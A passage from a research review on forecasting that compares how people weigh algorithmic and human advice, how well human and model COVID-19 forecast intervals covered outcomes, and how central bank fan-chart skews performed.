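Participants in the photograph experiment also gave the probability that their guess was within 10 pounds of the truth. On average, it rose from 71% to 80% after advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, but only to 75% after the same advice labelled as human. If we take these averages at face value and assume a bell curve, the first change is equivalent to narrowing a 90% interval by about 17%, and the second by about 9%. People's confidence therefore rose more when they thought the advice came from a machine, although they knew nothing about the machine's past accuracy.

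These results don't contradict Dietvorst's, because the people in Logg's experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline-passenger task without showing anyone's past results. Among participants choosing between the model and another person, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues point out that those experiments didn't find a general distrust of algorithms, though later papers often cite them as evidence of it.

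One of Logg's experiments suggests that experts who haven't seen a model's track record may still give its advice little weight. The experiment gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public advice on questions such as whether Britain would start the process of leaving the EU by July 2017. The public gave more weight to the advice when it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than the public. They had no bad record to react to, so their scepticism seems to have come from confidence in their own judgement. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the professionals worked for the government or its contractors and the two groups differed in many ways besides expertise.

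Experts' stated opinions of models may not predict how they will use one. In two studies, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023, *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*) found that people's stated preference for a human or algorithmic source did not predict whether or how they used its advice. A panel member who says she distrusts a model may still move her range towards the model's.

### Hearing about a record and watching one

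Experts may respond differently to a summary of a model's record, such as "eight of ten intervals contained the outcome", than to going through its forecasts and outcomes one by one. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed experiments that seemed to show that patients always prefer a human medical provider. Patients preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When they knew the AI had the better record, they clearly preferred the AI. Unlike most of Dietvorst's participants, they apparently favoured the better record, perhaps because a summary makes the comparison clear without showing individual mistakes.

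According to *In Praise of Computation* (2025), people are about evenly divided when they choose between a human and an algorithm. Many shift towards the algorithm when they learn something about it, but many also ignore relevant information.

The effect of feedback may also depend on the kind of forecast. In studies where people forecast from a list of clues, as with the MBA applications, feedback on outcomes makes them favour human judgement over algorithms. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that studies of time series have found the reverse. The studies with clues also asked people to choose a forecaster, whereas those with time series recorded how far people followed advice. Floods, epidemics and recessions all produce time series, so experts on them may not react as Dietvorst's participants did.

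Gaertig and Simmons, who study advice with and without a range, tested the effect of a track record directly and got mixed results. Participants forecast how many hits two baseball teams would make in total, and some first saw an adviser's forecasts for recent games next to the results. Seeing the record made people about 9 percentage points more likely to follow a statistical model in one experiment, but about 5 points less likely in the next. Gaertig and Simmons think the first result arose because participants didn't know how many hits were normal and learned this from the record. In the second experiment, everyone had that information.

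A third experiment found a drop of 4 points, but the adviser was a person whose forecasts were random, so people were right to follow them less. The earlier drop of 5 points was a mistake, because that model was better than they were. In a further experiment, everyone saw a record, and its quality varied. People followed good advice about 8 points more often than random advice, so they can tell a good record from a useless one. They seem to find it difficult to recognise that an imperfect forecaster is still better than they are.

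### Wide ranges and good reputations

People's judgements of a forecaster's record of hits and misses depend heavily on where the forecast ranges end. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 US residents that two geologists had forecast how far a flood would spread from a river. One gave a 50% probability to a range of 4 to 7 kilometres, and the other gave a 90% probability to a range of 2 to 9. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 kilometres, depending on their group. All these distances are outside the first range, and inside the second or on its edge. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), participants rated the first geologist 3.17 on average and the second 6.06.

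The two geologists had made almost the same forecast. On a bell curve, a 50% interval from 4 to 7 kilometres is equivalent to a 90% interval from 1.8 to 9.2, which would have contained all four distances. Over ten floods forecast this way, the first geologist should expect five misses and the second one. The first knew just as much as the second, but anyone who compared their records without looking at the stated confidence levels would dismiss the first.

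Where the outcome fell within the forecast range made hardly any difference to how people rated the forecast. In another experiment, 180 Norwegian students read that one hydrologist expected a lake to rise by 40 centimetres, and another expected 20 to 60. The students rated the second forecast about equally correct whether the rise was 40, 50 or 60 centimetres, and much less correct when it was 70. Their ratings of the second hydrologist's expertise and their trust in his future forecasts followed the same pattern. The rating of the single-number forecast fell steadily as the outcome moved away from 40.

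Teigen and colleagues also tested whether a better central estimate could compensate for a range that missed the outcome. One forecast said a flood would reach 2 to 8 kilometres, with 5 most likely, and the other said 5 to 7, with 6 most likely. The flood reached 8 kilometres. Students rated the wide range as more correct, even though the narrow one had the closer central estimate. Printing 90% beside the wide range and 70% beside the narrow one made no detectable difference.

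Before the outcome is known, width can have the opposite effect. When 250 people saw two ranges for a lava flow, with no confidence levels stated, 88% thought the geologist with the narrower range was more certain, and 87% thought that geologist had the more advanced prediction models. After the lava went beyond the narrow range, they rated the wide one as more correct. A panel worried about its reputation would therefore benefit from publishing narrow ranges for outcomes decades away and wide ones for outcomes expected soon, even if those ranges didn't reflect its actual uncertainty.

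People favor wider intervals only up to a point. Teigen and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Foster in which participants learned that the distance between Chicago and New York is 713 miles. Ninety per cent preferred an estimate of 730 to 780 miles to one of 700 to 1,500, even though only the wider range contained the true distance. But participants were asked which estimate they preferred, not which was correct, and the wider range gave very little information.

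Readers also seem to pay little attention to width when deciding whether to follow a forecast. Across twelve experiments with 17,615 people, Gaertig and Simmons found that adding a range to an adviser's best guess usually made people slightly more likely to follow it, by about 3 percentage points in the sports experiments. In one experiment on other people's preferences, participants chose the adviser's guess 34.8% of the time with no range, 40.6% with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a 95% interval. The difference in width had no visible effect, although on a bell curve a 95% interval is about 1.7 times as wide as a 75% one.

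Three of the baseball experiments showed some people past 90% intervals next to the results, so they could see when outcomes had fallen outside the range. The effect of adding a range did not depend on whether people had seen this record.

Together these results suggest that an expert who widens a model's range gets credit if the outcome falls inside it and loses little persuasiveness before the outcome is known. The interval score penalizes the extra width, but ordinary readers apparently don't. A panel that wants a fair comparison can convert every forecast to the same confidence level before counting hits, average the interval scores, or use past errors to estimate how much wider the model's ranges should have been.

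It is still unclear how experts change the width of their ranges when they learn a model's coverage. Most experiments, including recent ones, measure which forecaster people choose or how far they move a single number. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts for a fictional city, saw single-number advice and submitted a final forecast. When the advice came from two AI systems, people kept about a third of the weight on their own first number. The final forecasts were also single numbers, so the experiment could not show whether anyone became more certain.

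### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

A much larger test took place outside the laboratory in 2019. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether people and machines together could forecast world events better than people alone. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 1,085 people, who forecast 398 questions over eight months on subjects such as flu cases, oil prices and battle deaths. The forecasters were online workers rather than specialists. They gave a probability for each possible answer. On 154 questions the answers had a natural order, so the probabilities resembled a coarse range.

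The organisers' control group of 538 people saw no machine forecasts. The other 547 used a system called SAGE, which assigned them at random to three groups. The first saw charts of past values for the 177 of 398 questions that had them. The second also saw a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from past values. The third could also switch models and adjust the forecast.

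The table gives their Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. Benjamin and colleagues adjusted the scores for each question's difficulty, so that zero is average and lower is better. A quarter of the scores in each group were better than the figure in the last column.

| Group | People | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
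| Control | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and machine forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable machine forecast | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Access to machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. Adding the ARIMA forecast to the charts improved the mean by only 0.012 but the 25th percentile by 0.065. The control group had the best mean and median, but it used a different website, so comparisons with it don't isolate the effect of the machine forecasts. On the questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw the machine's forecast scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for skilled members of the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that forecasters need enough expertise to know when and how to use a model. Expertise here means a good forecasting record, which Logg's national security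 professionals may not have had.

People also used the machine forecasts better after training. The training lasted about half an hour and covered how each model worked and how to avoid trusting it too much or too little. Forecasters who took it were more accurate than those who read popular articles about forecasting instead, by a little over half a standard deviation.

The adjustable forecast could have shown how people revise a machine's range, but the forecasters who had it very rarely changed it. They could set the mean and variance of the forecast quantity, which would shift the range and widen or narrow it. Benjamin and colleagues included this option because *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) had reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. The group did not do well on the questions that had charts.

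SAGE's best combined forecast had an unadjusted Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the control group's best, 0.3398. Much of the gain came from pooling both sets of forecasters and from a better formula for combining their answers. On questions suited to the machine models, combined forecasts from people who could see a machine's forecast were 6% better than those from people who couldn't. Adding the machine's forecast to the combination improved the score by another 2 to 3%. None of these steps produced a statistically significant improvement by itself.

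SAGE also used track records mechanically, weighting each model by its past results. The best version gave a machine forecast eight times the weight of an average person's forecast on questions with a clear data series, and four times the weight on other questions. There were few past results to use at first, and each of the 28 candidate models varied so much in accuracy from question to question that their relative performance became stable only late in the competition.

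The machine and the crowd also tended to do well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores, so knowing in advance which to trust would have been valuable. Near the end, the team trained a program to predict which machine forecasts would beat the best combination of human ones. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

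## Did human revision improve epidemic forecasts?

Forecasters in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition could adjust the machine's range but rarely did. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists in London built a web tool that gave every forecaster a range to edit, and the edited ranges could be checked against reported cases and deaths within weeks. The tool's users often predicted cases about as well as a group of models did, but the outcomes fell outside their ranges far too often.

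### Editing a default range

For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected forecasts of weekly cases and deaths from October 2020 to March 2021. The forecasting tool showed participants a curve for each of the next four weeks, centred on the latest weekly figure. The curve's width was the same for all four weeks and depended on how much the figures had been changing in recent weeks. Participants moved the centre and changed the width by dragging on a chart or typing numbers. They could also consult testing data and other sources, including models. The software converted each curve into 23 percentiles, and the researchers averaged each percentile across participants to get a "crowd forecast".

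Participants shifted, widened or narrowed a default range from a very simple model that assumed no change. This model was a better starting point than its simplicity suggests. According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, around two-thirds of the case models on the CDC's platform did no better than assuming that cases would stay the same.

Bosse and colleagues compared the crowd with the median of the other models that research groups had sent to the German and Polish Forecast Hub, about five on average. The scores therefore measure how the edited ranges compared with those models, but not how much editing improved the default. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's weighted interval score, where lower is better, was 0.89 times the models' score for cases and 1.26 times for deaths.

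The crowd's case intervals were too narrow. Two weeks ahead, its 50% intervals contained 36% of the case counts and its 90% intervals contained 55%. Four weeks ahead, they contained 5% and 38%. The models' case intervals were also too narrow, but less so. Participants had narrowed the default ranges, as might be expected of people in the laboratory, and their ranges for four weeks ahead were only slightly wider than those for one week. The default may have encouraged this, since its width didn't increase with the forecast horizon.

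A forecast can have worse coverage and still score better if its misses are small. Suppose that in each of two weeks a crowd gives a 90% interval 20,000 cases wide and misses the outcome by 1,000, scoring 40,000 both times. A model gives intervals 60,000 wide. It scores 60,000 in the week its interval contains the outcome and 160,000 in the week it misses by 5,000. The model has 50% coverage and the crowd has none, but the crowd's average score is 40,000 and the model's is 110,000, where lower is better. In Germany and Poland, the crowd's central estimates of cases were closer to the truth than the models', and its scores varied less.

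Bosse and colleagues suggest correcting people's intervals by widening them afterwards. For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's 50% intervals needed to be about 1.4 times as wide, and its 90% intervals about 2.2 times. A single multiplier would have corrected both if errors had followed a bell curve, but large misses were more common than the middle of the crowd's distribution implied. A correction based on the 50% intervals would therefore have left the tails too thin.

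### Forecasting the spread and letting a model do the rest

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) reports a thirteen-week follow-up in the summer of 2021 with 90 participants. Some used the same tool as before. Others forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and a model calculated cases and deaths from it. Some did both.

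This hybrid tool began with a model's estimate of the reproduction number, which participants could adjust. They gave a range for each of the past two weeks and each of the next four. The past two weeks were included because recent infections take time to show up in the data. The model drew 1,000 possible paths from these ranges, simulated the resulting infections, and allowed for the delay before people test positive. To forecast deaths, it applied a further delay and multiplied cases by a fixed death rate, both estimated from the past four weeks.

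Small revisions to a reproduction number have large effects on forecast cases. Suppose there are 1,000 cases this week and each round of infection takes a week. A reproduction number between 1.1 and 1.3 gives about 1,460 to 2,860 weekly cases after four weeks. Raising the upper limit from 1.3 to 1.4 increases the highest forecast by about a third, to about 3,840.

The table shows scores for two-week-ahead forecasts relative to the European Forecast Hub's combined forecast, so a score below 1 is better than the Hub's. Bosse and colleagues scored the forecasts once on the raw counts and once on their logarithms, which treats errors as ratios.

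| Target | Forecast | Score, raw counts | Score, logarithms | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Hub | 1 | 1 | 38% | 69% |
| Cases | People, directly | 1.03 | 0.96 | 31% | 69% |
| Cases | People, through the reproduction number | 1.20 | 0.93 | 46% | 62% |
| Deaths | Hub | 1 | 1 | 77% | 100% |
| Deaths | People, directly | 0.89 | 0.99 | 54% | 85% |
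| Deaths | People, through the reproduction number | 2.10 | 1.98 | 15% | 46% |

Whether people forecast cases better than the models depends on the scoring. Raw scores depend mostly on the weeks around the July peak, when everyone forecast too many cases and the Hub overshot least. Scoring on a logarithmic scale gives more weight to the weeks before the peak, when forecasts were too low and the Hub's were lowest. A planner who fears missing a surge has some reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

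The hybrid did badly on deaths. Participants could preview the cases their reproduction numbers implied, but they couldn't preview deaths or change the death rate. That rate was probably changing quickly because of vaccination, the Delta variant and a shift in the ages of those infected. Participants who knew this had no way to include it in the model. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that even for cases, participants may have adjusted the reproduction number until the preview matched a forecast they already had in mind.

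Each coverage figure in the table is based on only thirteen forecasts, so the gap between 69% and 62% reflects a difference of one week's forecast. The Hub's forecast also included the crowd's, which may have made the two look more alike than they were.

British officials published a reproduction number that a panel had agreed on. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes how the panel gave several models equal weight, combined their estimates statistically and rounded the resulting range outwards to one decimal place. A range of 0.93 to 1.08 would become 0.9 to 1.1, which is a third wider. Members discussed the results every week but dropped a model only if it contained a clear error or behaved in a way that had no epidemiological justification. Nobody can observe the reproduction number directly, so there is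 no simple count of how often the panel's ranges contained the true value.

### Judgement at the start of the pandemic

The forecasters in these studies had months of data. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) covers forecasts made in April 2020, when there was much less. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople four questions about the pandemic at the end of the year. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone gave a best guess and then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table shows how many of the ranges contained it.

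| Question | Experts | Laypeople with high numeracy | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

Experts did much better than laypeople, but on every question their ranges contained the correct answer less often than the experts expected. Their median forecast of UK deaths was 30,000, and the official count was 75,346. Asking for a best guess first may have made the ranges narrower, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just given. Only the deaths question had an official count as its answer, since the other three answers depended on later estimates of how deadly the virus was.

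These hit rates are also weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because everyone was forecasting the same pandemic. A single surprise could make even careful experts all miss. The survey shows that experts as a whole were too optimistic about deaths in 2020, but not how often they would be right across many epidemics.

American experts made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed specialists in disease modelling thirteen times between February and May 2020, when few models were public. Recchia and colleagues report that in mid-March, 18 of these experts together gave an 80% interval of 10,500 to 81,500 for the US cases reported by 29 March. The count was 139,061, and 15 of the 18 had given no figure that high. Their interval for US deaths in 2020, 195,000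 to 1.2 million, contained the official figure of 379,705. The nine-month forecast apparently did better than the two-week one because its interval was so wide.

In March 2020, the British government's scientific advisers agreed that infections were doubling every five or six days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* describes an analysis, presented on 20 March, that put the doubling time at about three days. Over two weeks, infections would grow five- to sevenfold at the advisers' rate and about 25-fold at the faster one. The advisers' view matched estimates from the best-established modelling groups, which relied mainly on data from China. Like the Nankai panel, the advisers were using judgement to decide which models to believe, and that choice mattered more than the width of any one model's range.

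### Combining people's forecasts with models

Researchers can collect human and model forecasts separately and combine them by formula, instead of asking people to revise a model's range. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) combined US case and death forecasts from 46 models and two public forecasting websites by taking a weighted average of each percentile. If a model's 90% interval is 40,000 to 100,000 cases and a person's is 50,000 to 70,000, equal weights give 45,000 to 85,000.

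The combined forecasts of cases were better than those from models alone, but the combined forecasts of deaths generally were not. McAndrew and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. It covers six forecasts of cases and six of deaths, all from a period when the epidemic was declining. The average person also skipped 71% of the forecasts, compared with 34% for the average model, so the researchers had to fill many gaps with estimates.

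*Chimeric Forecasting* (McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues, 2024), a later study of influenza, fitted an epidemic model to both human forecasts and hospital admissions data. Twenty-five people forecast when admissions would peak in ten US states and how high they would go. The model's predictions more than four weeks ahead were better than those of the same model fitted to admissions data alone, but its shorter-range predictions were worse near the peak.

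It is hard to estimate from admissions data alone how many people can still catch the virus, so the ordinary model's estimate tended to be very high, which produced forecasts of explosive growth. Adding the human forecasts lowered that estimate, which reduced the predicted peaks and could make the ranges much narrower. This worked in a flu season, presumably because the forecasters knew roughly how bad flu seasons get. In a pandemic with a new virus, the same knowledge might cause a model's forecasts to exclude explosive growth just as it was beginning.

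Experts can also be right to narrow a range. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) reports a flu study in which a simple model gave substantial probability to a peak of fewer than 200 hospitalisations. Experts correctly considered such a low peak implausible. Their ranges were narrower than the model's, and their forecasts of the peak were about as accurate.

### Why people did better on cases than on deaths

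Knowledge of policy could explain why people forecast case numbers well in Germany and Poland, since a model that only extends past trends can't respond to a lockdown until it affects case counts. Germany announced a partial lockdown on 2 November 2020 and tightened its testing criteria nine days later. Every forecast overshot when cases stopped rising, but the crowd of human forecasters adapted fastest.

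Policy news helps less in forecasting deaths, because many of the people who will die in the next two weeks are already among the reported cases. A model can estimate the delay between reported cases and deaths more reliably than a person can. In the German and Polish study, a model that predicted deaths from earlier cases scored 1.22 relative to the Hub, while one that used only past deaths scored 1.79.

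The British results make this explanation less certain. On raw counts, people forecasting directly did slightly worse than the Hub on cases and better on deaths, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Knowing about policy may have misled them. The UK lifted its last restrictions on 19 July 2021, which gave them reason to expect more infections, but cases had peaked two days earlier. Forecasts made on 19 July were among the worst of the study.

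Another reason for caution is that a typical crowd forecast in the German and Polish study combined only six people's answers. Most participants forecast just once, and the only two who took part every week co-wrote the study. The result may reflect the skill of a few professional epidemiologists rather than human judgement in general.

More forecasters would probably have improved the central estimates, but not the coverage. Averaging forecasters' percentiles produces a range as wide as their average range, however many take part. Researchers can instead average the probabilities, which gives a wider range when forecasters disagree. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) notes that this makes the combined range too wide if each forecaster is well calibrated. The extra width might be an advantage here, because these forecasters' own ranges were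 too narrow.

### What weekly scores can say about a worse pandemic

Weekly forecasts of COVID-19 cases were about an epidemic that had already begun. Good scores on them don't show that an expert can give a sound interval for the probability that a much deadlier epidemic will start in the next ten years. These scores are more relevant to estimating how bad an outbreak could become, although most of the forecasts concerned ordinary weeks.

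A study of Ebola suggests that experts may underestimate the chance of the largest outbreaks. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experts during the last months of an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each district, the experts spread 20 chips, each worth 5% of the probability, over possible numbers of cases. Overall they did about as well as two models. They scored best on whether a district would have at least 20 cases, probably in part because few districts did. But they overestimated how often a district would have at least two cases and tended to underestimate how often one would have at least 20. For January 2020, they gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22. The method may have contributed to the underestimates, because experts could not express a 2% chance with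 5% chips.

A much worse pandemic would probably begin as COVID-19 did, with little data and few tested models. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues argue that human judgement is most useful at this stage, but in March 2020 human forecasters badly underestimated the speed of growth. Correcting for overprecision might have helped. The German and Polish crowd's intervals later needed to be 2.2 times wider. Widening the American experts' interval for 29 March by the same factor, on a logarithmic scale because epidemics grow multiplicatively, would have produced a range of about 3,100 to 279,000 cases, which included the true figure. But the upper end would have been 90 times the lower end, and nobody yet had the record of misses needed to choose the factor.

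## Does it help when experts skew a range towards bad outcomes?

Widening the American epidemiologists' interval of March 2020 would have lowered its bottom end as well as raising its top, although the concern was only about high case numbers. An expert who fears a surprise in one direction can instead skew the range by moving one end further than the other. Researchers have tested the skewed forecasts of inflation and economic growth that central banks have published since the 1990s. In most tests the skew did not make the forecasts more accurate, and in some it made them less accurate.

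### How the Bank of England built its fan charts

A fan chart shows a forecast as shaded bands that widen into the future, with darker shading for more likely outcomes. The Bank of England has the longest record of skewed fan charts, starting in February 1996. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, chose the most likely value for each coming quarter, the width of the bands, and how far they skewed to one side. Members consulted models and past forecast errors, then used their judgement.

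*How informative are central bank assessments of macroeconomic risks?* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2011) quotes the Bank's example of a skew. In 1997 several British building societies, which are savings institutions owned by their customers, became banks and gave those customers windfall gains. The Bank thought people would most likely spend only a small part of the money in the first year. But it also thought spending was much more likely to be above that amount than below it, so it skewed the forecast upwards.

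The Bank's forecasts used a two-piece normal distribution, which consists of the left half of one bell curve and the right half of another, joined at the most likely value (the mode). Three numbers define it: the mode, a width σ and a skew γ. The standard deviations of the two halves are

lower half: σ / √(1 − γ)

upper half: σ / √(1 + γ)

When γ is 0, the halves match and the result is an ordinary bell curve. When γ is positive, the lower half is wider. Both halves have the same height where they join, so the wider one contains more of the probability.

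Suppose a committee thinks growth next year will most likely be 2%, with a standard deviation (σ) of 1.26 percentage points, and then decides that the risks are on the downside.

| | Symmetric (γ = 0) | Skewed (γ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely growth | 2% | 2% |
| Standard deviation of lower half | 1.26 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of upper half | 1.26 | 1 |
| Average (mean) growth | 2% | 1.2% |
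| 90% interval | −0.1% to 4.1% | −1.6% to 3.4% |
| Chance of growth below 2% | 50% | 67% |
| Chance that the economy shrinks | 6% | 21% |

The skew more than triples the chance that the economy shrinks, but a reader who looks only at the central forecast sees no change. Most central banks that Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld surveyed publish the mode as their central forecast. The two researchers find this odd, because forecasting the most likely value makes sense only for someone who thinks small errors are as bad as large ones.

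The Bank measured skew as the mean minus the mode, which here is −0.8 percentage points. The gap is about half the standard deviation of the whole distribution, which makes the distribution roughly as skewed as the most skewed inflation forecasts that Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld examined.

### Did the stated skew predict anything?

If a committee's skew contains information, inflation should on average come out above the mode after an upward skew and below it after a downward one. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld tested this with the Bank's inflation forecasts from 1998 to 2010 and those of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, from 1999 to 2006. They divided each forecast's error and its stated skew by its standard deviation, to make forecasts of different widths comparable, and fitted a line:

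outcome minus mode = a + b × (mean minus mode)

A slope b of 1 would mean that readers could take the skew at face value. A slope of 0 would mean that the skew predicted nothing, and a negative slope would mean that inflation tended to go in the opposite direction to the skew. The table gives the slopes for the Bank of England.

| Quarters ahead | Slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.13 |
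| 3 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.52 |
| 5 | −1.02 |
| 6 | −0.30 |
| 7 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.71 |

Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld could reject a slope of 1 at every horizon except two years. The two-year result is weak support for the committee's skews, because the slope turned negative when they analysed that horizon alone instead of all the horizons together. The committee also got the direction right in only half of its skewed two-year forecasts. In their published version (2012), Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld report no significant evidence that stated skew was related to later errors for either bank at any horizon.

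The Swedish data are weak evidence because there were only 27 forecasts, and dropping the first one changed the slope at the longest horizon from 0.27 to −1.06. The Riksbank stopped publishing skewed fan charts after 2006.

A central bank can act on the risks it sees, which might explain some of the results a year or two ahead. If it expects inflation to overshoot, it can raise interest rates, and if that works, the error that the skew predicted doesn't occur. But interest rates take time to affect inflation, so this can't explain the results for the next few quarters, when the Bank's slopes were already close to zero or negative.

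Skew may be too hard to judge. To skew an inflation forecast correctly, a committee has to identify which influences, such as oil prices or exchange rates, have lopsided risks, estimate how lopsided they are, and work out the effect on inflation. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld note that many central banks base the width of their forecasts on past errors rather than judgment. Yet those banks often make statements about skew, which is harder to estimate than width.

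### Testing the centre, width and skew separately

Comparing a committee's whole forecast with a model's can't show which judgement helped, because a good central estimate might hide a bad skew. Entropic tilting avoids this problem by adjusting a model's forecast to match one feature of the experts' forecast at a time. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) traces the method to work by Robertson and colleagues in 2005.

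The researcher starts with a model's simulated outcomes, each with the same weight, and chooses a feature to match, such as the experts' average forecast. Many sets of new weights would produce that average. Tilting picks the set closest to the original. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) explains that "close" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. When the feature is an average, the solution has a simple form:

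new weight of an outcome = old weight × e^(λ × outcome), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

The researcher adjusts λ until the forecast's average matches the experts'. Suppose a model gives growth of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3% a chance of 20% each, so its average forecast is 1%, and the experts' average is 0.5%. The required λ is about −0.26, which makes each outcome's weight 0.77 times that of the outcome one point lower. The new chances are about 31, 24, 19, 14 and 11%. If growth turns out to be 0%, the experts' judgement helped, because the tilted forecast gave that outcome a higher probability than the model did. If growth is 2%, their judgement made the forecast worse, because it lowered the probability of that outcome. Scoring both forecasts this way and averaging the scores over many quarters shows whether the experts' average improves on the model's.

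In this example, tilting the average also narrows the distribution slightly. A researcher can prevent that by adding a second condition that keeps the variance fixed. They can test a judgement about skew in the same way, by matching the skew while holding the centre and width fixed.

*Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?* (Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell, 2021) applied the method to forecasts of British growth and inflation. It defined judgement as the difference between professional forecasters' distributions and those of statistical models. The forecasters were not necessarily editing the models' output, so the study tested what their judgement would have added to a model's forecasts rather than how they would have revised forecasts they had seen.

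The three kinds of judgement had different effects. Forecasters' judgements about the centre of the range tended to improve accuracy at short horizons and when the economy was unusually uncertain. This fits the German and Polish epidemic forecasts, where people's central estimates of cases were better than the models'. Their judgements about its width made short-horizon forecasts worse but could improve forecasts of extreme outcomes at longer horizons. A plausible reason is that a model can learn the size of short-term errors from many recent examples, while the past is a poorer guide to how uncertain the economy will be in two years.

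Using forecasters' views about skew generally made forecasts worse. Galvão and colleagues found gains only in longer-range growth forecasts, from a period after the Great Recession of 2008–09 when the models' estimates of the risk of a downturn fell more slowly than the risk itself. So in the one case where skewing helped, the forecasters gave bad outcomes less weight than the models did, which is the opposite of stretching a model's range to allow for a disaster.

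### Models that estimate the bad tail

A model can also produce a skewed forecast without anyone's judgement. Ordinary regression estimates the average outcome under given conditions, but quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile. To estimate the 5th percentile of growth, it fits a line to past outcomes and penalises each point of growth below the line 19 times as heavily as each point above it. About 5% of past outcomes then fall below the best-fitting line.

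Economists call an estimate of growth in a very bad year "growth-at-risk". Suppose that after a credit boom, the 5th percentile of a model's growth forecast falls by three percentage points but the median falls by only half a point. The forecast is now skewed downwards because of how past credit booms ended.

*When Growth-at-Risk Hits the Fan*, by Lloyd, Mantoan and Manuel, compares the Bank of England's fan charts for growth with models of this kind. The models estimated the bad tail better, especially at medium-term horizons, while the fan charts were generally better in the centre. A simple combination of the two produced the best forecasts, and more elaborate combinations would have improved them little. For example, if the fan chart put the chance of a shrinking economy at 6% and the model put it at 20%, an equally weighted average would be 13%.

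These results suggest that the committee should set the centre of the forecast and a model should contribute the lower tail. A later comparison provides weaker evidence for using a model in the lower tail. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) tests forecasts from 2004 to early 2025. It concludes that models were more accurate than the fan charts in the tails for growth, but much of that advantage was in the upper tail or at particular horizons. The next table shows the paper's scores for the lower tail alone, which contains recessions. Positive numbers mean the fan charts were more accurate, and negative numbers mean the models were.

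| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tail of growth | 0.35 | 0.62 | −0.19 | −1.53 | −0.12 |
| Upper tail of inflation | 2.91 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.51 | −0.10 |

For recessions, the models were clearly better only when forecasting two years ahead. They may also have benefited from hindsight. Aikman and colleagues searched for the variables that produced the best scores, and their growth model includes an adjustment for the pandemic quarters that no committee could have made in advance.

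For high inflation, the fan charts did better at every horizon up to two years. This is consistent with the finding that the Bank's skew predicted nothing, because the upper tail of a forecast also depends on its centre and width. A committee that knows about coming changes in taxes and energy bills can position the whole distribution more accurately, which improves the upper tail even if the skew is useless.

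Models use past downturns to estimate the risk of very bad outcomes, so they are likely to miss a new kind of crisis. *Fan charts around GDP projections based on probit models of downturn risk*, an OECD working paper, describes a model that skews the forecast according to the estimated chance of a downturn. When applied to the OECD's June 2008 forecasts using only earlier data, the model produced ranges that included the extreme outcomes of the financial crisis for five of the G7 countries. But the paper acknowledges that the model would probably miss risks from Brexit or a trade war. Forecasters may have only judgement to rely on for such risks, even though it has a poor record on skew.

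### Is a skew a forecast or a warning?

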